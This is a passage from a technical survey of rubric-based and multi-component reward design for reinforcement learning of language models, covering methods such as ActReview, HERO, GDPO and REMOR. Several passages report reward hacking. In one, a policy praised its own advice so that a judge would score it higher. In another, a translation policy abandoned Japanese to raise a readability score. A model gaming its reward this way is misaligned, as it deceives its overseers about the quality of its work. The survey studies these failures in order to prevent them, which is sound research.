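In the implicit version, the judge $f_\phi$ reads the prompt $x$, the response $\hat{y}$ and all the criteria $d_j$ with their labels, then returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. A sensible judge could give A a 7 and B a 4. This version also needs only one call per response. With 16 rollouts and 7.5 criteria, that means 16 calls per prompt, compared with 120 if every criterion is marked separately. However, a single rating doesn't show which criterion lowered it. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with the implicit version.

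Marking each criterion separately can still be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps, which works out at roughly 95,000 marks.

RLVR is the special case of rubric rewards with one criterion. If $k = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and a program sets $c_1$ to 1 when the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, the explicit formula returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A longer rubric can combine program checks with a judge's marks, as in the RLR3 method.

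### What the weighted sum gains and loses

Scoring several criteria gives GRPO more differences in reward to learn from. The four-item rubric can produce 14 different rewards, while a pass-or-fail check can produce only two. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured the effect on a model that rewrites search queries. The share of groups containing any difference in reward was 6.5% with a pass-or-fail reward and 44% with a graded one. This increase cannot be attributed to the rubric alone, because the graded reward also included a program's score for the search results.

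Separate marks also average out some of the judge's errors. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if each mark has independent random error with variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the rubric above, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.5, so the typical random error is a little over half that of a single mark. Combining marks doesn't reduce consistent errors. A judge that accepts any claim made in a confident tone will make the same mistake on every criterion.

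The tie between A and B is a more basic problem. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that different patterns of marks can earn the same sum, and that fixed weights don't reflect how well a criterion separates the current rollouts. They borrow a model from the statistics of exams. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality $\theta$ and that the probability of meeting criterion $j$ is, in the usual form of the model,

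$$P(c_j = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The marks then serve as evidence about $\theta$. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO across four sets of rubric tasks.

This model still ranks responses by a weighted sum, with the values of $a_j$ as the weights. The main change is that the weights are estimated from data instead of chosen by a person. This could backfire in peer review because the model assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality. If finding the shared patients has little to do with how many routine points a review makes, that criterion would get a low $a_j$ and could count least, even though it is the most important.

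### Criteria that carry their own answer

How much a judge must know depends on how the criterion is worded. To apply "Identifies the main flaw in the evaluation", the judge must work out what the flaw is, whereas it only has to read the review to apply "States that some patients appear in both the training and the test data". Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, call the first kind presupposing and the second constitutive. They had four judges mark 5,386 criteria and compared each judge's marks with those of a fifth. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones. Only 59 of the criteria were presupposing, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but agreement was lower on presupposing criteria for all four judges.

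Judges also differ in strictness. On 100 marks that people had checked, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 25 undeserved passes and no undeserved fails, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 1 undeserved pass and 13 undeserved fails. Under GRPO, a judge that passes or fails nearly every rollout on a criterion effectively removes that criterion from the reward.

A constitutive criterion moves the hard part of the judgement from the judge to the rubric's writer, who then needs a source for the necessary knowledge.

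### Where the information comes from

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with having a judge score responses directly, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench (clinical conversations with physician-written criteria) and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions).

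Their most informative experiment used HealthBench for training too. They trained on about 3,500 of its prompts, tested on 1,000 others, and varied what the reward was based on:

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Judge's direct score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without references | 32.0% |
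| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote with references | 35.9% |

Expert answers helped, but much of the gain from rubrics didn't depend on them. Showing the judge an expert's reference answer added 7.8 points to direct scoring, and having a model turn these answers into criteria added 12.0. Rubrics written without reference answers added 8.1.

The rubrics may have helped because they came from a stronger model than the judge and supplied knowledge the judge lacked, but results with other rubric writers suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%. The Qwen model is unlikely to have more medical knowledge than GPT-4o-mini, yet its rubrics still beat direct scoring by 8 points. A specific list to check apparently helped the judge use knowledge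 it already had. HealthBench may overstate this benefit because its scores also come from checklists, and training with any checklist encourages a policy to cover more points.

The smaller differences deserve little weight. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the judge with a reference, but the gap is 0.3 points. What appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in one of their comparisons and 37.2% in another, so the 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over human ones could also be chance. Scores on this benchmark have since risen much higher. *RubricHub* reports 69.3 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on a collection of about 110,000 rubric examples.

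In the same experiments, having a wide range of criteria seemed to matter more than weighting them carefully. The policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 37.2% without pitfalls, 38.8% without importance labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that pitfalls didn't help because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

One of their printed medical rubrics has a simpler problem, a sign error. The rubric is for a question about how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 units, but the recommended dose is about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. Their formula gives pitfalls a positive weight on the assumption that they describe avoiding a mistake, but this pitfall, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection",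 describes the mistake itself. A response that recommends all 780 units with no warning, and meets only the criteria for the calculation and the patient's data, should earn 0.32 but would earn 0.49 with the pitfall as printed. This rubric comes from a different dataset than the comparison of pitfalls, so it can't explain that result, but it shows how easily a sign error can get into thousands of generated criteria.

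### A source for the judge, or the prompt alone

The judge can also be given the passage that the rubric was based on. Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory used a large model to write questions from about 100,000 scientific documents, each question with 5 to 10 criteria. The policy received only the question, while a smaller judge received the rubric and the original passage. The judge could give part of a criterion's weight for a partly correct answer.

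On new questions, Llama 3.1 8B earned 26.1% of the available reward before training, 41.8% after SFT and 71.7% after GRPO. These results come from a single run. The same judge scored answers in training and in this test, so some of the rise may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Tests with fixed answers are better evidence, and accuracy on them rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, and from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K. GPQA questions have four options, so the model started at about the level of guessing, and part of its gain there may reflect learning to answer in the expected form.

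Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, went the other way and used no references at all. From the prompt alone, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric, and another model writes small programs for any exact requirements, such as a word limit. Both stay fixed during training. A judge marks each rubric criterion yes, part or no, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. It also gives the whole response a separate score out of 10, because good marks on separate points don't guarantee a coherent answer. If $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_c$ the share of program checks passed and $s_g$ the overall score divided by 10, the reward is

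$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

For prompts with nothing a program can check, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ falls during training, so the overall score gradually counts for less. With everything but the reward held constant, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored as follows on IFEval, which tests exact instructions, and WritingBench:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
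|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Existing reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

With a third benchmark included, the last three rows average 47.2, 47.8 and 49.9. The programs therefore added more to the rubric than the overall score did, mostly on exact instructions. The rubric's advantage over the overall score was in writing, where it led by 4.7 points.

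That advantage is surprising because the same judge was less accurate at recognising good responses with the rubric (77.0% on RewardBench v2) than with an overall score (80.0%). A policy can evidently learn more from one reward model than from another equally accurate one, depending on how they spread their scores. An overall score out of 10 may leave many rollouts tied that a rubric can separate. Accuracy on fixed pairs is therefore a poor basis for choosing between rubrics and overall scores.

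A few examples can be enough to turn experts' unwritten knowledge into a rubric. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The explanations became four criteria, which the team tested against held-out grades before using them in training. A conference could do the same with experienced referees, although criteria for reviews are much harder to agree on than criteria for search queries.

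### ActReview: criteria from the policy's own failures

A rubric drawn from a reference lists what a good answer contains, but it may omit the mistakes a particular policy tends to make. Ma and colleagues address this in *ActReview*, which applies rubric rewards to peer review. In one task, their model receives a paper and a type of weakness, such as insufficient theoretical support, and writes a *diagnostic claim* stating what is wrong. In the other, it receives that claim and writes a suggestion that covers what to revise, where, how and for what purpose.

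The training data come from 15,819 papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP. Ma and colleagues split the papers' reviews into about 40,000 individual criticisms and matched each with the part of the authors' rebuttal that answered it. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each pair as a claim and a suggestion. For example, if a reviewer called the baselines weak and the authors added a tuned one, the suggestion would be to add that comparison, with a note on where it belongs. The rewritten text has to read like a first review, and the policy never sees the rebuttal. People checked 500 of these examples and accepted 84.8%.

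An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned both tasks through SFT on 90% of the data and GRPO on the rest. For each GRPO example, GPT-5.4 received several outputs from the fine-tuned model, a human-written reference and a reference it had written itself, then wrote a rubric for that weakness in that paper. If the outputs repeatedly suggested "more experiments" without naming any, the rubric could require a specific experiment. Each rubric has *hard constraints* and weighted *soft requirements*. An output that breaks a hard constraint gets a reward of 0; otherwise, its reward comes from the soft requirements. Programs check the format and GPT-5.4 grades the content.

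Ma and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones:

| Training | Diagnostic claims, overall | Suggestions, overall |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| GRPO with one fixed rubric for each task | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| GRPO with a judge's direct score | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| GRPO with a rubric for each example | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Training with the fixed rubric produced slightly worse suggestions than no reinforcement learning. Any competent suggestion can meet a criterion such as "is specific", so it does little to identify the best of eight rollouts. A judge with no rubric did better, presumably because it could respond to the details of each paper. Gunjal and colleagues also got weak results from a generic list of criteria.

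The gain of 4.7 points from the direct score to the individual rubrics is harder to interpret. The individual rubrics drew on two references and the policy's failures, and there was no version with references alone. GPT-5.4 also rewrote the training data, wrote the rubrics, gave most of the reward and produced the scores in the table. A policy that learned GPT-5.4's preferences would score higher in this table even if its suggestions had not improved.

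In the human evaluation, annotators with reviewing experience compared the final model with other systems on 200 examples, with a tie counted as half a win. On technical accuracy, the model's claims won 49.6% of comparisons against GPT-5.1 and 50.1% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its suggestions won 51.3% and 53.1%. These results are consistent with equal quality, although the model is much smaller. Its suggestions did better on usability for revision, winning 56.3% and 63.5%. The model also beat earlier reviewing models on technical accuracy, winning between 58% and 76% of comparisons. But the annotators didn't compare the four kinds of training, so the order in the table still depends on GPT-5.4's scores.

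In a separate check of 175 examples from newer papers, 28% of the model's outputs contained a technical error and 6% contained a severe one, the lowest rate of severe errors among the systems tested. When Ma and colleagues named a weakness that the paper didn't have, the model correctly declined to write a claim in 78% of 360 cases and invented a problem in the rest.

Ma and colleagues kept only weaknesses that a revision could fix, so the policy isn't trained to dispute a paper's novelty or point out flaws that revision can't fix, though these are often the reasons to reject a paper.

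### Revising the rubric during training

A policy's mistakes change as it trains, and some are hard to anticipate when writing a rubric about a subject such as medicine or poetry. *Reinforcement Learning With Rubric Anchors*, from 2025, describes one of the larger early efforts, with more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters gained 5.2% on open-ended benchmarks after training on only about 5,000 examples. Rezaei and colleagues recount that during this work the policy began adding sentences that called its own advice highly relevant, and the judge often accepted these claims.

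Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria as training proceeds. At each step, they pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A language model lists differences that the existing rubric misses and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight remain for each prompt after duplicates are removed. All rollouts for a prompt are scored with the same extended rubric, so GRPO's comparisons remain fair, but rewards from different steps are not directly comparable.

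They also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a heavily weighted criterion lowers this limit, but only if it belongs on the complete list.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method beat fixed human-written rubrics by up to 8%. The tests included benchmarks such as GPQA as well as held-out rubrics with none of the new criteria, so the gains didn't come simply from meeting criteria the policy had helped create.

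An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how a false claim could become a rubric criterion. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses earn full marks, though one adds a needless remark about solubility and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues present the second addition as a good quality that the rubric overlooks, but it is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. If a model turned that claim into a criterion, the policy would be trained to repeat the error. In peer review, an objection that sounds new and incisive could become a criterion in the same way, without anyone checking it against the paper.

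Other methods try to repair the rubric before training starts. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) revises the rubric for each prompt and compares the versions using synthetic pairs of responses. A language model makes the comparison, and the paper warns that this model may misjudge responses it can't verify, such as complex code. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs defects in advance, and it describes a simple complement called rubric dropout, which leaves out randomly chosen criteria at every step so that the policy doesn't train on a fixed rubric. Neither approach guarantees a complete rubric, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that gaps can make a policy's responses worse even when the judge marks every criterion correctly.

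### Rewriting the question

Some prompts are too open-ended for any rubric. A request to explain machine learning has thousands of good answers, and a list of required facts would penalise most of them. Zhang and colleagues, at Amazon and Georgia Tech, change such questions so that each has a core answer that a rubric can specify.

Zhang and colleagues first collect answers from four strong models and extract the key points. A model then picks one or two of these points and invents a realistic situation in which those points form the answer. They then discard questions that give the answer away or contradict themselves. To write the criteria, a model compares a strong answer with one from the policy and looks for what the policy missed, much as in *ActReview*. Finally, they keep only questions on which the untrained policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

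In one example, a user asks what testosterone level is safe in men. A model told only to narrow the question rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so they would give GRPO no training signal. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to references that the rewriting model made up, but this guideline exists, and the problem is that the question tests recall of one number. Their own method produced a case about a powerlifter with a level of 1,450 ng/dL and asked for reasoning about natural and artificial causes. Ten of its 13 criteria were met by some of the four responses but not others.

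The steps appear to depend on one another. These are the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares whole responses:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.0 |
| Rubric rewards on the original questions | 68.6 |
| Questions reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 |
| Narrowed without key points | 73.6 |
| Full method without the pass-rate filter | 69.7 |
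| Full method without the policy's answers when writing criteria | 71.1 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

Rubric rewards on the original questions did worse than no reinforcement learning. The second-to-last row also provides the comparison missing from *ActReview*. It removes only the policy's own answers from the rubric writer's input, which lowered the score by 5.4 points. The size of the overall gain is less certain. It shrank from 5.5 points to 2.6 when Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a newer judge, and accuracy on exact instructions fell from 84.0% to 82.3%.

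Narrow criteria can also cause problems outside their scope. For a shopping assistant, training with criteria specific to each request raised average helpfulness to 69.7, from 54.8 with program checks alone. But duplicate recommendations rose from 2.8% to 13.2%, and invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five general criteria for every request reduced these rates to 1.6% and 7.7%, with helpfulness at 68.8. A fixed rubric was a poor reward on its own in *ActReview*, but here it worked well for preventing faults that criteria written for a single request would be unlikely to cover.

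Rewriting would be harder to justify for peer review. "Review this paper" could become "Some patients appear in both the training and the test data. What does this mean for the reported accuracy?" That question would be easy to mark because it has a definite answer, but it shows the policy where the flaw is, and finding the flaw is a referee's main job.

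## Combining the parts into one reward

A review can earn one score from a citation check, another for its rating and a third from a judge with a rubric. Any rule for merging these scores into one reward also determines how much of one quality the policy can give up in return for more of another.

### Four rules applied to one group

Suppose the policy writes four reviews of a paper, each with four citations. A program computes $c$, the share of citations that appear in the search log, and a judge gives the text a quality score $q$ from 0 to 1. Review A's citations are all in the log, but it has almost no content, and B is only slightly better. C is a fair review with one citation missing from the log. The judge gives D a high score, although three of its four citations are missing from the log.

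A designer could merge the two scores in any of these ways:

- A weighted sum, here $0.5c + 0.5q$.
- A gate, which gives $q$ if every citation passes and 0 otherwise.
- A product, $c \times q$.
- A ranking, which orders the reviews by $c$ and uses $q$ only to break ties. The best review gets 3 points and the worst gets 0.

Each cell below gives the reward, with the GRPO advantage in parentheses:

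| Review | $c$ | $q$ | Sum | Gate | Product | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.550 (−1.34) | 0.10 (+0.30) | 0.100 (−1.52) | 2 (+0.45) |
| B | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.600 (+0.45) | 0.20 (+1.51) | 0.200 (−0.17) | 3 (+1.34) |
| C | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.575 (−0.45) | 0 (−0.90) | 0.300 (+1.18) | 1 (−0.45) |
| D | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.625 (+1.34) | 0 (−0.90) | 0.250 (+0.51) | 0 (−1.34) |

The sum reinforces D most strongly. Each bad citation lowers the reward by 0.125, which a quarter-point increase in quality offsets. Lowering the weight on quality raises the amount needed, but higher quality can still make up for bad citations. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the weight, as B would get the highest reward if quality were weighted 0.48 instead of 0.50. ReviewRL also uses a sum, with equal weights, but in effect it ranks reviews by the judge's verdict first.

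The gate gives B the highest reward and stops quality from compensating for a bad citation. However, C, with one bad citation, gets the same reward as D, with three, so the policy can't learn that C is closer to passing. If all four reviews failed, the policy would learn nothing from them. The policy could also evade the gate by citing nothing, because a review without citations has no bad ones. The designer must decide whether such a review passes. The hard constraints in *ActReview* are gates of this kind. *RLMR* (2025), a method for creative writing, instead adjusts the score from a writing reward model according to whether the response meets every checkable constraint, such as a word limit.

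Multiplying the two scores gives the highest reward to C, the most balanced review. A score of 0 on either measure makes the reward 0, but above 0, a high score on one measure can still offset a low score on the other, and D still gets a positive advantage.

Under the ranking, no amount of quality can make up for one bad citation, so training reinforces A, even though it is nearly empty, and discourages C. Quality also counts only when reviews tie on the check. If $c$ measured the exact distance from the human rating, hardly any reviews would tie, and the designer would have to round $c$ to a few levels first.

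*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses tie-breaking for questions about images. A judge reads all the rollouts that passed the verifier and sorts them into tiers. If it ranks one rollout first, two tied in the middle and one last, they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives bonuses of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The judge doesn't score rollouts that fail the verifier, and no rollout gets a bonus if fewer than two pass.

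### HERO: a band around the verifier's verdict

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents HERO, a method that combines a program that checks mathematical answers with a reward model that scores solutions. HERO lets the reward model rank the wrong answers.

The rule-based checkers and the reward model both made many errors. On 750 answers to problems whose solutions are awkward to compare, the best rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. At a low threshold, the reward model, AceMath-7B, accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. When training used the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems fell from about 75% at step 50 to practically zero.

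A plain weighted mix of the two signals didn't help. Tao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker. The resulting policies averaged 55.9% to 58.7% on four easily checked tests and scored 60.2% to 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 hard-to-check problems. Training with the checker alone gave 58.3% and 61.0%. Tao and colleagues say the mix destabilises training, although these final scores show a lack of improvement, not a collapse.

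Their explanation is that the reward model's scores blur the line between right and wrong. This is easy to see if the scores enter the mix unscaled. In the illustration below, the plain mix is the average of the checker's 0 or 1 and the model's score:

| Solution | Model's score | Plain mix | Advantage | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.5 | −0.58 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
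| Right | 6 | 3.5 | +0.96 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| Wrong | 7 | 3.5 | +0.96 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −1.35 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The plain mix discourages a right solution and encourages a wrong one. HERO prevents this through *stratified normalization*. It separates the right solutions from the wrong ones and rescales the model's scores within each set, so that they fit into a narrow band around the checker's verdict. If $r$ is the model's score for a solution, and the minimum and maximum run over the solutions in the same set, the reward is

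$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{r-\min r}{\max r-\min r+\epsilon} & \text{if the checker gives 0}\\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{r-\min r}{\max r-\min r+\epsilon} & \text{if the checker gives 1}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.05, the setting for easily checked problems, wrong solutions earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. For other problems, the team widened the bands to 0.1 on each side. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, every right solution outranks every wrong one, so HERO is a ranking with tie-breaking that also controls the size of the gaps.

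The narrow band limits the reward model's influence only when a group contains both right and wrong solutions. If all the solutions are wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the width of the band, and the reward model's scores alone determine the update. For example, four wrong solutions with scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether $\alpha$ is 0.05 or 0.2.

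Grading the wrong solutions is a risk, but much of the benefit also seems to come from it. When only the wrong solutions had graded rewards and the right ones all earned the same, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard-to-check ones. Grading the right solutions mattered less. The checker presumably marked some right solutions as wrong, and a high score from the reward model gives these some credit.

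HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the model's scores vary widely. As printed, the formula multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same factor, which GRPO would cancel when it divides by the rewards' standard deviation. The weight can have an effect only if it is applied to the advantages, as the name "variance-aware advantage reweighting" implies. Tao and colleagues attribute to it gains of 1.2 points on the easily checked tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math.

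They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 problems of each kind, or 1,000 of each for the mixed set. These are its average scores on four easily checked tests and two hard-to-check ones:

| Training problems | Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| | Checker | 58.3% | 57.1% |
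| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| | Checker | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| | Checker | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO came first in every comparison. With a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, it also came first on average, by 2 to 7 points. Although HERO is meant to help where checking is difficult, its lead was largest after training on easily checked problems and smallest after training on hard-to-check ones, where it beat the reward model by only 1.7 and 2.8 points.

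The way Tao and colleagues sorted the problems may explain this. They generated a solution to each problem and labelled the problem hard to check if the solution failed the checker. A solution can fail because the checker mishandles its format or because it is wrong, so the "hard to check" set probably contains many problems that were simply hard to solve. The table may also be unreliable, because the reward model's four scores on the easily checked tests are identical for hard-to-check and mixed training, which looks like a copying error.

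### Why the component with the larger spread wins

HERO gives priority to one signal. A designer who wants two signals to count equally might expect equal weights to do it, but under GRPO a component's influence depends on how much it varies between rollouts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that if the components are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between component $i$ and the advantage is

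$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another 5, the advantage correlates with them at 0.20 and 0.98.

In an extreme case, they trained small models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese is to read. The readability reward varied more. The policy based on Llama 3.2 learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. One answer was in simplified English and scored 0.99 for readability.

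Ichihara and colleagues fix this by normalising each component separately within the group and adding the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{i,k}-\text{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\text{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales. A language model judge preferred the Llama policy's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, up from 35.6% with ordinary GRPO. With a Qwen model the win rate was 88.8%, even though the accuracy and readability scores were barely different from their starting values. The Qwen win rate therefore reflects something that neither reward measured.

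Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed the same method in *GDPO* to solve a different problem. GRPO normalises the total reward, so when one rollout beats another, it gets the same advantage whether it wins on one pass-or-fail reward or on two. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image captioners, proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish combinations of rewards that add up to the same total. Normalising each reward separately makes a win on both rewards count twice as much as a win on one. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages again, this time across the whole batch of prompts.

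That last choice matters for the four reviews. Normalising $c$ and $q$ separately and adding them gives advantages of −0.11 for A, +0.17 for B, −0.07 for C and +0.01 for D. The citation check and the judge almost cancel, so this group has little effect on the policy. Ordinary GRPO gave the same reviews advantages of up to 1.34 in either direction.

Equal influence still doesn't guarantee equal progress, because some rewards are easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. In comparable runs with a smaller model, the policy reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the larger model's answers ran over. What worked was to give the length reward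 only to right answers. These are the results on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for every answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for every answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

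A review's headings and citation format are similar to the length limit. InternReviewer learned them almost at once, and a designer could withhold the reward for them until the review's substance reaches some standard.

The most serious drawback of separate normalisation for judged tasks is that it can amplify noise. In a plain sum, a judge whose scores differ by 0.01 has almost no influence next to a citation check that some rollouts fail. After separate normalisation, it has as much influence as the check. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a weight of $w$ into $w/\sigma$, so a reward gets the most weight on the prompts where it varies least. Pass-or-fail rewards suffer little from this because their standard deviation can't be tiny in a small group, whereas the standard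 deviation of a judge's continuous scores can be.

Adding correlated rewards also counts what they share more than once. Suppose a designer adds a citation check to two judge scores, for depth and insight, that correlate at 0.8. With equal weights, the advantage correlates at 0.84 with each judge score but at only 0.47 with the check. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this overlap by *whitening* the rewards, which means transforming them to be uncorrelated before adding them. With three rewards for tool use, whitening led to 3.8% higher training reward than GDPO but slightly lower accuracy on new problems.

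Whitening can reverse the effect of a reward. When two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening penalises the model for earning the lower-weighted one once the correlation between them passes 0.55. In a mathematics run where the rewards for correctness and format were nearly identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

A reward that rarely varies has the opposite problem. If the citation check gives the rollouts different scores in only one group out of ten, normalising it can't give it any influence in the other nine. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under GDPO a reward's contribution across the batch is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising rewards and then adding them still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards continue to interfere.

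One response is to go back to a ranking but soften it. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, normalise a primary and an auxiliary reward separately and add the advantages if their signs agree. If they conflict, the combined advantage is approximately

$$A_{\text{pri}}\left(1-\tanh\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)$$

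where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the auxiliary reward. The bracket is always positive, so the auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage but can't change its sign. With $\alpha$ at 1, a primary advantage of +1 and an auxiliary one of −2 would add up to −1, but this formula gives +0.04. Unlike a gate, it still distinguishes between outputs that fail the primary check. When the primary check treats every rollout alike, the auxiliary reward decides alone, as in HERO.

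Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with correctness as the first priority and brevity as the second. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 59.9%, compared with 51.0% for GRPO, 50.9% for GDPO and 53.4% before training. More of its answers also stayed within the length limit. More than two fifths of the accuracy gain over GRPO comes from one small test, the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 21 of 30 problems instead of 14, so the true advantage may be smaller. On the larger tool-use tests, its accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 87.7% for GRPO.

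### REMOR: fitting the weights to people's choices

All of these methods leave the designer to decide which reward matters most. Asking readers instead seems natural, and Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) did this for peer review in *REMOR*, before their work on figures and outside context. Their reward has nine components. Eight are the shares of the review's sentences that a classifier labels as having a particular quality, such as criticism, praise or suggestions. The ninth is METEOR, which here measures how much of the manuscript's wording the review repeats.

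The weights come from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, fitted to votes from an earlier study in which people compared pairs of reviews by humans and AI systems. The weights were scaled to add up to 9. METEOR received 8.67, suggestions 0.16, and importance and relevance 0.11. The other six, including criticism, received 0.01 each, and only because the weights had to be positive.

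They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO. REMOR-H used the fitted weights and REMOR-U gave all nine components a weight of 1.

| | Human reviews | After SFT | REMOR-H | REMOR-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Praise | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
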